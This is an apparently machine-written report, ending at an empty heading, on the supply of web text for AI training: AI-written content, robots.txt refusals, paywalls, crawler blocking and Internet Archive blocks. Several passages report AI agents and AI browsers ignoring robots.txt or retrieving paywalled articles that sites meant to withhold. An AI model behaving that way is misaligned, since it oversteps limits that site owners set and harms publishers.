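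Machine-written text is often fluent, so rules that look for repeated lines or missing punctuation don't remove it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated its share in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58 percent of the total. In August 2026, 24 percent of these pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

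| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | About 6% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

The last two rows suggest that a larger crawl would contain a higher proportion of machine-written text, because most of the extra pages would come from sites with few links.

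These percentages depend on detectors that make many mistakes. The main one, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages crawled before 2022, when almost none could have been machine-written. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5 percent. It caught 72 percent of AI-written English texts in one standard test, but only 36 percent in other languages. If θ is the true share of AI pages, the share a detector flags is

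flagged = θ × detection rate + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

With the rates for English, the detector would flag about 27 percent of pages if the true share were 32.8 percent. But its detection rate ranged from 66 to 100 percent across the test sets. Solving the equation for θ gives a true share of 36 percent at the lowest detection rate and 23 percent at the highest. Visokay and colleagues use a second detector and a more detailed model, and report an interval of 32.2 to 33.4 percent, which looks too narrow given how much the detection rates vary.

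*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, used the same detector but flagged only 10 percent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The survey used a stricter setting, which flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and did not correct for the AI pages it missed. If the detection rate is 72 percent, the corrected share is still only 13 percent. The stricter setting would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages to match the 33 percent found by Visokay and colleagues. Short pages may explain part of the gap, since Pew doesn't report excluding them.

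New pages contain far more AI text than old ones. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages in the July sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date that software can read, so this group may not be typical. But Pew cites a study based on the Internet Archive that also found AI text in 35 percent of newly published websites.

AI text complicates the growth estimates for the web. If the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens in 2024, when the AI share was around 7 percent, about 475 trillion were on pages without AI text. With growth of 0 to 10 percent a year and an AI share of 24 percent, the same calculation gives 390 to 470 trillion for 2026. Unless the web has grown faster than that, the amount of text on pages without AI text has fallen. The calculation excludes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so it exaggerates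 any fall in human-written text.

Detectors can't fully separate human-written pages from those containing AI text. If 328 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, then at the rates above, removing every flagged page would eliminate 236 of them, along with 30 human-written pages. Of the 734 pages left, 92, or about one in eight, would still contain AI text. Some AI text may be useful for training, and developers also generate it deliberately, but it can't count as new human writing. Crawls from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, but they also lack everything written since.

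## Measuring how many websites refuse AI crawlers

Some of the text that remains after filtering comes from websites that ask AI developers not to take it. Estimates of the share of websites that do this range from under 1 percent to more than 60 percent, depending on which sites researchers examined and what they counted as a refusal.

### How a website refuses a crawler

A website states its rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. A short one might read:

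```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay off the whole site. In the last two, the owner asks all other crawlers to skip the search pages. The file has no separate rule for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so CCBot may copy everything except the search pages.

Robots.txt rules apply to crawlers by name, so a site that objects to AI training has to list the crawler of every company it wants to keep out. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, notes that robots.txt also can't set a price or verify that a program calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

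Terms of service are a legal agreement between a website and its users. They can make finer distinctions, such as allowing search engines but forbidding AI training, but they are written in ordinary prose and most crawlers ignore them. Neither terms of service nor robots.txt stops a download, so a refusal reduces the amount of text that crawlers are permitted to use. It reduces the amount they can access only if the site also blocks them by technical means.

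### The audit of 2024

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) published the best-known count in *Consent in Crisis*. They examined the websites behind the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma datasets. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each dataset, about 3,950 after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three. For each domain, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from the Internet Archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

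They weighted each domain by its tokens:

restricted share = tokens from refusing domains ÷ tokens from all domains

Suppose a dataset contains a newspaper with 91 million tokens and nine blogs with 1 million each. If only the newspaper refuses AI crawlers, 10 percent of the domains but 91 percent of the tokens are restricted.

| Tokens from domains with a full refusal in robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
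|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest domains | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | Nearly 45% |

The increase began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google had given site owners crawler names to refuse.

The figure for the largest domains describes only a small part of the text. In C4, refusals covered 28 percent of the tokens from the largest domains and 5 percent of all tokens. Among the random domains, 3.4 percent refused. If that rate also holds for the tokens outside the largest domains, and x is the largest domains' share of C4, then

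28x + 3.4(1 − x) = 5

and x is about 6.5 percent. On this assumption, the largest domains account for 1.8 of the 5 percentage points, and the many small sites account for the other 3.2.

Terms of service restricted far more text, 45 to 55 percent of tokens. The margins of error are large, from 15 percentage points either way for C4 and Dolma to 30 for RefinedWeb. Only 15.7 percent of the random domains had restrictive terms, so the total probably depends on a few restrictive domains with a lot of text.

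Many of these terms forbid crawling in general, and clauses about generative AI became common only in 2024. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a later survey of ordinary European websites, looked for terms that reserve rights against data mining or AI training and found them on fewer than one site in a thousand. The high figure for terms of service is therefore weak evidence of how many owners object to AI.

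### Which crawlers sites refuse

Sites refused OpenAI far more often than its competitors. Among C4's largest domains in April 2024, the shares of tokens behind a full refusal were:

| Organisation | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI training | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% |

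Longpre told 404 Media, in *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, that site owners can't check hundreds or thousands of crawlers, so they overlook less prominent companies. Some owners also get the names wrong. The audit found that 4.5 percent of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's documented crawler. Anthropic told the researchers that the first two were not its crawlers.

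These differences matter because Longpre and colleagues count a domain as restricted if it fully refuses any one of seven organisations, including the Internet Archive. A developer would lose the 28 percent for C4's largest domains if it treated a refusal to one organisation as a refusal to all, but 13.3 percent if it relied on Common Crawl and followed only the rules for CCBot.

The audit also leaves out partial refusals. A newspaper that closes its article archive to crawlers but leaves its home page open counts as unrestricted, which makes the total too low.

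The audit samples websites from three old datasets. C4 dates from April 2019, and none of the three includes pages crawled after June 2023, so the audit misses newer websites. But using older datasets also avoids a bias in more recent samples. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse its crawler tend to disappear from lists of domains based on its latest crawls. The older datasets predate most of the refusals, so they still contain those sites.

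A new refusal does not remove copies already held. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies made before the refusal. Much of the same writing remained in copies from other sites. The share of documents that had a 50-word passage in common with a New York Times page fell from 0.354 percent to 0.267 percent, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

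### The forecast and the later counts

Longpre and colleagues projected their series forward with a standard statistical model. They expected refusals to cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens by April 2025, bringing the total to roughly 7 to 11 percent. In the largest domains, they expected an increase of 7 to 11 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues' removal provides a check on the forecast three months before that date. It eliminated 8 percent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens, which is within the forecast range. The method is similar, although FineWeb-Edu differs from the forecast's dataset in containing only educational English pages. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model from the same Swiss universities, shows the same loss, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. In a dataset of other languages, the loss was only about 4 percent.

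Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report a higher figure in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited websites and checked whether CCBot could still fetch each address in August 2025. Sites had closed off pages containing more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024. Because this count includes partial refusals and leaves out less popular sites, which refuse less often, it doesn't show that refusals more than doubled after January, but it suggests that counting only full refusals misses a lot.

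Most other recent audits count websites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6 percent of the top million sites fully refused GPTBot. Since 4 percent refused even Google's search crawler, some of the sites refusing GPTBot probably refuse nearly all crawlers. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tracks about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Half of them refuse no AI crawlers, and a quarter refuse more than 20.

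Thunderbit and Zyte, two companies that work with web data, have surveyed popular sites. Thunderbit read the robots.txt files of 7,248 sites in the top 10,000. Zyte surveyed 11,100 popular pages, and its employee Andrews reports the results in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. In Zyte's survey, 12.7 percent of sites refused an AI crawler by name. The "four in 10" includes another 27.2 percent that supposedly refuse all crawlers, but another Zyte article on the survey puts that share at 1.4 percent. The lower figure is more plausible because a site that refuses every crawler also keeps itself out of search engines.

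| Audit | Sites examined | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top million | 10.6% refuse GPTBot |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top thousand | 25.2% refuse GPTBot |
| Thunderbit, 2026 | 7,248 of the top 10,000 | 20.3% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Andrews, 2026 | 11,100 popular pages | 12.7% refuse an AI crawler by name |
| Andrews, 2026 | Newspapers in that survey | 64% refuse an AI crawler by name |
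| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 news publishers | 49% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | 0.7–3.8% opt out of AI training |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, but none of them suggests another jump like the one in 2023. One possible reason is that refusing AI crawlers can reduce a site's traffic. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of refusing them.

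### Refusals that site owners never chose

Lawenda's survey is the newest and largest of these. It covers sites in Germany, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic that Common Crawl had recorded. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

Most of that difference comes from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops. It writes its customers' robots.txt files and by default adds a line refusing AI training. Archived copies indicate that the line appeared between August and September 2026. The line accounts for 78 percent of Czech refusals, and without it the Czech rate would be 0.84 percent. When owners have to turn on a refusal themselves, as with settings from Cloudflare and Squarespace, at most 2.1 percent of a company's sites have one.

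Lawenda also measured the bias from using Common Crawl's lists. He drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak registry and found that 4.30 percent of the reachable ones refused AI crawlers, compared with 2.94 percent of those on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of the refusals, mostly from sites that refuse CCBot.

Ranked popular sites were 4 to 13 times as likely to refuse AI crawlers as unranked ones. A survey of popular websites therefore overstates how much of the web is closed to AI, while a count of all sites gives a small shop the same weight as a newspaper with millions of articles. Weighting sites by their number of tokens gives a better estimate of lost text than either method.

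### Whether the refused text is better than average

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with 4 percent of those rated low.

Refusals also affect sources of obscure facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a revised version of a factual quiz for language models. Its developers dropped every question with a source website that used robots.txt to refuse crawlers from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This step alone cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855, a 30 percent reduction.

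Such losses had little effect on models in Fan and colleagues' experiments. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5 percent with the full dataset and 42.8 percent without the refusing sites. It was 42.6 percent when they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for another 4 percent of the tokens. The models trained without the refusing sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on deliberately misleading claims. In a separate experiment, medical knowledge improved when they added back medical sites that had refused.

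All these models trained on the same number of tokens, drawn from a dataset of more than 4 trillion. The experiments therefore test whether the mix of text got worse, not what happens when a developer runs short of text. Small models also can't store many rare facts, so larger ones might lose more from the same restrictions.

### Whether crawlers obey

Most crawlers that collect training data for the large companies seem to follow robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested this on websites set up for the study and monitored for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. The exceptions were ByteDance's Bytespider and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Smaller operators did much worse. Of 23 crawlers belonging to third-party AI assistants,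 20 never requested robots.txt.

Programs that fetch a page for a user are a growing exception. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that OpenAI's and xAI's did not honour robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person starts the request, while Anthropic makes no such exemption. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.3 percent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3 percent. TollBit has an interest in the problem because it sells a service that charges bots for access. Its figure also covers all AI bots, not just those that gather training data.

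General-purpose agents can also break a site's rules after reading them. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to scrape websites. A GPT-based agent fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83 percent of the time, but complied in only 14 percent of cases.

A page that a user's assistant fetches can also end up in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a company trains on its users' chats, text from a site that refuses GPTBot could enter the dataset through ChatGPT-User.

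### Legal force

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal effect. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, which for online content must be done in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. By July 2026, 23 providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed a code of practice that commits them to following robots.txt, according to ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt*.

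Courts haven't settled what counts as a valid reservation. The New York Times puts its reference to Article 4 in a comment inside robots.txt, which people can read but ordinary parsing software skips. It is also unclear whether a default such as Shoptet's expresses the rightholder's own decision. Lawenda cites a 2025 ruling by Hamburg's higher regional court on this point. A website's owner may not hold the rights to its text, as on a forum where users write the posts.

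According to Longpre and colleagues, robots.txt is not enforceable in itself in the United States, though terms of service may give a site grounds to sue. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a case about agents rather than training, and reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The two sides disagreed over whether the agent had to identify itself to the retailer's site.

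Some developers go further than the law clearly requires. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies each refusal retroactively, so if a page's owner opts out this year, it also deletes copies from earlier crawls. For such a developer, a refusal reduces the existing stock of training text as well as future additions.

### New ways to state a preference

Several organisations have proposed signals that describe how a developer may use a text instead of naming crawlers. With Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, a site can add a line to robots.txt that permits search but refuses training:

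```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The TDM Reservation Protocol lets publishers reserve their rights under EU law in a separate file, a page's code or the server's response. RSL links robots.txt to a licence. IPTC recommends 13 techniques to publishers, but few use the newer ones. Of its roughly 500 publishers, nine had a TDM Reservation file, three had a file called ai.txt and two used RSL.

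Content Signals has spread much further, but mainly because Shoptet made it a default. Content Signals accounts for 81 percent of Czech refusals and 75 percent of Slovak ones. In Germany, Hungary and Poland, most refusals still name individual crawlers.

No single standard has replaced these competing signals. A workshop report from the IETF (2026), the main body for internet standards, separates preferences about crawling a page from preferences about using it when a model answers a question. An audit based only on crawler names in robots.txt would already miss most Czech refusals, so later counts must include the new signals to be comparable.

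### Counting only openly licensed text

The strictest count includes only text that has no copyright or whose owners have explicitly permitted reuse. Kandpal and colleagues say their Common Pile is the largest such collection. They accepted public-domain works and text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use or altered versions, and sources where someone other than the rightholder might have attached the licence.

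The collection comes to 7.6 terabytes before filtering, often rounded to 8. At 4 bytes per token, that is

7.6 trillion bytes ÷ 4 = 1.9 trillion tokens

Computer code makes up 4.8 terabytes of this, and without it about 0.7 trillion tokens remain. Open web pages contribute only 260 gigabytes, or 65 billion tokens, although the team searched 52 Common Crawl archives. That is about 0.05 percent of the estimate for all of Common Crawl.

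These figures are a lower limit on openly licensed text, because the team concentrated on English and could find web pages only if their licences were clear. Common Corpus, a similar collection with more languages, has 7.4 terabytes, but adding the two together would count shared sources twice. Authors who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind.

The Common Pile is large enough to train a small model. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and similar training compute. The 2-trillion-token run must have repeated some text, since the collection holds only 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering. Llama 3's training set was eight times as large as the Common Pile.

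The table compares this total with looser counts of permitted text. Its first two rows apply the audits' shares to the 510 trillion tokens estimated for the indexed web.

| What counts as permitted | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Text from sites with no refusal in robots.txt (8% refused, January 2025) | 470 trillion |
| Text from sites with no restriction in their terms of service (45–55% restricted, April 2024) | 230 to 280 trillion |
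| Openly licensed text in the Common Pile | 1.9 trillion |

The first two rows are rough estimates because the shares come from filtered datasets that are mostly English. Refusals appear to be less common in other languages, so the first row may be somewhat too low. The third row also includes books and code that are not on the indexed web.

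## Paywalls and crawler blocking on publishers' sites

Disallowing crawlers in robots.txt stops only those that obey it. To stop the others, a publisher can put its articles behind a paywall or block crawlers at its server. These barriers differ in how much text they withhold. One common kind of paywall sends the whole article to anyone who requests the page, including a crawler.

### What a crawler saves at each barrier

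Some paywalls run on the website's server, which checks for a subscription before it sends the full article. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use this method, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). A crawler with no login receives only what the publisher shows to everyone, usually the headline and opening lines.

Other paywalls run in the reader's browser. The server sends the complete text, and a script then covers it with a request to subscribe. MIT Technology Review, National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer do this. Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's code without running its scripts, so it can save articles that non-subscribers can't see.

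CJR tested two AI browsers, which have a built-in agent that reads and clicks for the user. Its reporters asked for a 9,000-word article that MIT Technology Review reserves for subscribers, and both OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet retrieved the full text. The same companies' ordinary chatbots replied that they couldn't, because the magazine had blocked their crawlers. Without that block, the paywall would not have kept the text from the chatbots.

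A hard paywall reserves every article for subscribers, while a metered one allows a few free articles a month. The meter often tracks this count with a cookie, a small file that the site stores in the reader's browser. A crawler that discards cookies looks like a first-time reader on every page, so it can save the whole site unless the server counts visits by network address. A registration wall requires a free account instead of payment. A crawler without an account gets either an excerpt or the full text, depending on whether the check runs on the server or in the browser.

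Sites can also block crawlers by network address or behaviour. The server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, examines each request before answering. It may refuse addresses belonging to a known crawler or a data centre, visitors that request pages faster than anyone could read them, or programs that fail a test a normal browser would pass. People Inc., an American magazine publisher, began blocking unapproved bots by default in early 2026, and the number it blocks rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*).

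| Barrier | What a crawler usually saves | Sign of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall in the browser | The whole article | None, since no text is missing |
| Paywall on the server | Headline and opening lines | A short page that loads normally |
| Meter based on cookies | The whole article | None, if the crawler discards cookies |
| Registration wall on the server | An excerpt or a login form | A short page or a redirect |
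| Block by address or behaviour | An error message or a test page | An error code, or the same short text at many addresses |

Crawler blocks mostly stop crawlers that identify themselves, as Common Crawl's does. An AI browser appears in a site's records as an ordinary Chrome session, so a publisher that tries to block it may also block human readers.

### Detecting the missing text

A web server answers every request with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means success, 403 means the server refuses to send the page, and 429 means the visitor has made too many requests. A server can return 402 to request payment. The code 404 means the page doesn't exist, which suggests that it was deleted or the link is wrong, rather than that the site is blocking access.

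Common Crawl stores the responses to unsuccessful requests separately. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.75 tebibytes of these "non-200 responses" in compressed form, compared with 87.78 tebibytes for successfully fetched pages. The ratio doesn't measure blocking, because the non-200 responses include redirects and deleted pages, and the size of an error message is unrelated to the length of the blocked article. They also exclude every page that robots.txt disallowed, since the crawler never requested those.

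Error codes miss most paywalls too, since a page with only two paragraphs of an article normally returns 200. A better method is to take addresses that an earlier crawl saved in full, request them again and compare the lengths of the main text. Suppose 1,000 articles once had 1,000 tokens each, and a new crawl finds the following:

| Result of the new request | Articles | Tokens still available | Tokens lost |
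|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 600 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Code 200, but only 150 tokens | 250 | 37,500 | 212,500 |
| Code 403 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Code 404 | 50 | 0 | 50,000 |

Only 64 percent of the site's text is still open, even though 85 percent of requests succeed. Barriers block 31 percent of the text, and the other 5 percent was on pages that have since been deleted.

A page can be short for reasons other than a paywall, such as a redesign that moved the text. Google asks publishers to label subscriber-only text in a page's code with the property "isAccessibleForFree", so a crawler can check for that label. Common Crawl marks files as truncated when they exceed its size limit, so that mark does not indicate a paywall.

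The estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the whole web uses an average page length from Common Crawl, so articles that a server cut short already count at their shortened length. Subtracting their full length from the estimate would remove the missing text twice.

### How common paywalls are

Felix Simon and Lucas Graves of Oxford's Reuters Institute surveyed leading news outlets in the United States and six European countries in 2019 and found that 69 percent of the newspapers charged for at least some online articles. In the United States, the share rose from 60 percent in 2017 to 76 percent in 2019. The share of news text behind paywalls was lower than these figures, because most newspapers with a paywall still gave some articles away.

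Academic publishing, by contrast, has become more open. Heather Piwowar and colleagues estimated in 2018 that at least 28 percent of all journal articles were free to read, including 45 percent of those published in 2015. Even free papers may be hard to crawl in bulk, since a publisher can let people read a paper while blocking programs that download thousands.

Both surveys predate publishers' efforts to keep out AI companies by restricting bots. In May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, changed its rules to disallow every bot it has not approved. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports the same change at Reuters and Time. So far, only about 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers refuse all bots by default in robots.txt, according to the bot-tracking company Known Agents.

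### Why publishers are adding barriers

Most free news sites earn their money from advertising, which depends on people visiting. Search engines used to send readers to publishers' sites in return for copying their pages. If an AI system answers the question itself, the reader may never visit, and the publisher earns no advertising revenue from that reader. Robert Thomson, chief executive of News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, has said that his company will try to persuade AI firms to pay for its journalism and will sue those that don't.

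Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (mid-2026) that some of the most heavily crawled types of website lost as much as 40 percent of their human traffic in under a year. That is the worst case, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling bots. Publishers claim that unpaid copying will lead to less new text. The figures measure visits rather than the amount of writing, so this claim remains an inference, though a reasonable one for companies that pay reporters out of advertising revenue.

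Bots also cost money to serve. Deck cites a Known Agents index in which bots made 34 percent of page views on more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites over 90 days. About 29 percent of those bots were related to AI. If that share also applies to page views, AI bots made about 10 percent of all page views. Weiss and colleagues put bots at more than half of all internet traffic, presumably by a different measure. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes blocking but acknowledged in a June 2026 Techdirt article that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline.

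Barriers also let publishers sell access. Dow Jones's chief development officer told Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, that the company is using the new rules to tell outsiders to negotiate for access. The Wall Street Journal's list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with News Corp worth over $250 million.

### Cloudflare's default

More than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare's network, so its default settings affect far more sites than any single publisher's decision. Cloudflare introduced a one-click option to block AI crawlers in September 2024 and reported in July 2025 that more than a million customers had chosen it. If each customer had one website, those sites would equal about 3 percent of the 34.2 million domains in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl. Their share of the text could be quite different because websites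 vary so much in size.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it was "changing the default to block AI crawlers unless they pay creators". The change applied to domains newly added to its network, and the press release described it as a question that owners answer when they sign up. Existing sites kept their settings, so the new default closed off little of the text already online, but it may close off a growing share of what people publish on new sites.

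Nobody has published a good measure of how much Cloudflare's blocking has reduced the amount of available text. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, said in December 2025 that it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July. That exceeds the 250 billion pages estimated for Google's index, so the total must include many repeated requests for the same pages. The one-year report has no comparable figure, but it shows that training accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. This rise doesn't show that the blocks failed, because the figures include refused requests and training's share can grow without crawlers collecting more pages.

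Crawlers that serve several purposes are harder to block. Google's crawler collects pages for both its search engine and its AI products. A site can refuse AI training through a separate name in robots.txt, but a network block must either stop the crawler entirely or let it in. Few publishers can do without Google, which supplies about 88 percent of referral visits by Cloudflare's count. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. Google can therefore also reach more text than a new developer with an unknown crawler.

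*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes Cloudflare's 2026 plan to give site owners separate controls for bots that crawl for search, for training and for tasks on a user's behalf. The controls were due to start on 15 September. Owners could allow each kind of bot, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertisements, and the default was to block training bots on pages with advertisements. Blocking training bots would also block the Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers that serve both training and search. This puts pressure on those companies to split their crawlers, but a site that blocks training bots before the crawlers are split could lose its search traffic.

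Cloudflare has also tried to let sites charge crawlers for each page they fetch, through a system called Pay Per Crawl. In June 2026 it added settings that let owners vary the price or exempt some pages (Cloudflare, 2026). It is now promoting a different model, Pay Per Use, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as paying publishers when their content appears in results or otherwise creates value. The one-year report gives no total for payments under either system, so it is not yet clear how much text has become available for a fee.

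### Paywalled articles in Common Crawl

Digital Content Next, the trade body for online publishers, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop copying and sharing its members' paywalled articles. Skrenta had already written that the crawler never logs in or uses any method designed to evade restrictions. Both sides could be right about the facts. The Atlantic explained in November 2025 that an ordinary request can retrieve a subscriber-only article if the publisher's server sends the full text and relies on the browser to hide it. Publishers could prevent this by having their servers check for a subscription before sending the text, but articles saved earlier would remain in the archive.

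In the other dispute, over removal, a group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of Common Crawl for dozens of their websites in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The News/Media Alliance sent a letter on their behalf. Its proposed ban on using the archive for AI would restrict the main source of open training datasets, including those that university researchers use.

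Digital Content Next alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with removal requests and only later said the cost prevented it from doing so. Tobitt reports that in June Digital Content Next's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, but had said earlier that nobody at Common Crawl ever described removal as instantaneous or complete. Common Crawl continues to publish new archives, and the one for November 2026 has 2.20 billion pages.

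Common Crawl's search tools may report "no captures" for a removed page, but Skrenta writes that this result reflects how the index works and not what the archive stores. An estimate based on the index of how much text these removals have taken away would therefore include text that anyone can still download.

Fan and colleagues removed sites that refuse crawlers, along with news publishers, which together had supplied 12 percent of their dataset. If that share held for the indexed web, closing all such sites completely would remove about 60 trillion of its 510 trillion tokens, a modest loss. A developer's coverage of recent events would suffer much more, because few other sources report news first-hand.

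Some of this text may still reach developers through intermediaries. In November 2026 The New York Times and three other newspapers sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, alleging that it bypasses paywalls and sells scraped articles to AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). AI browsers are another possible route, since they can read an article once a subscriber logs in. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what users view in its Atlas browser, and that it excludes pages that block its crawler even if a user opts in.

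### Blocks on the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages that anyone can view. Publishers fear that AI companies could use it to get articles they can't take from the original sites. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, the New York Times has had what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block" in place since late 2025. The Financial Times blocks all bots, including the Archive's, from its paywalled articles. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes the Guardian's head of licensing, who worried most about the Archive's API because it offers structured data in bulk, and considered the Wayback Machine itself less risky.

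Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted 382 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Archive's bots in May 2026, up from 241 in January. Part of the increase comes from a wider search. The January count used a database of 1,167 news sites, while the May count added sites from outside it and looked for more bot names. Dividing 382 by 1,167 would overstate the share of sites that disallow the bots. Both counts include sites that disallow a name the Archive says it doesn't use, so some of the blocks have no effect.

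There is little evidence that AI companies have used the Archive to get around publishers' blocks. No publisher confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened to its articles. The Next Web cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found material from the Internet Archive in major training datasets. This shows that archived text reached developers, but not that they used it for that purpose. Graham says the Archive limits download rates and monitors for scraping, and its terms allow only research and scholarship. But publishers have little reason to rely on those terms, since they have already seen AI companies ignore the publishers' own terms.

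Archivists and researchers object to losing access because of what AI companies do. EFF points out that newspapers edit and delete articles, sometimes without notice, and that an archived page is often the only record of the original. More than 200 journalists signed a statement supporting the Archive. One of them, B.J. Mendelson, edits a newsletter in a part of New York State where several local news outlets have closed, and he depends on archived copies of their articles. Of the 382 sites in the May count, 342 are local.

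Blocking an archive can reduce the supply of text more permanently than a paywall can. A publisher can later remove a paywall or sell access to the articles behind it, but if it deletes an article that no archive was able to save, the text may be lost.

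## Logins and closed platforms: where public conversation went

Social platforms can close off text that outsiders used to download, as Twitter and Reddit did in 2023. People can also start new conversations in places that were never open, such as Discord servers or WhatsApp groups. Website audits can detect only the first change, because they take a list of sites that have already been crawled and check which ones now block crawlers.

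Suppose the members of a woodworking forum wrote 20,000 posts a year from 2010 to 2019, then moved to a private Discord server and kept writing at the same rate. At the end of 2026, the forum still has its 200,000 posts and the server has 140,000. Outsiders can't read 41 percent of what the group has written, including everything from 2020 on. An audit would correctly find that none of the forum's posts is restricted, but it would leave the server's posts out of both the restricted text and the total, because no list of websites includes the server.

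### Twitter, Reddit and Stack Overflow

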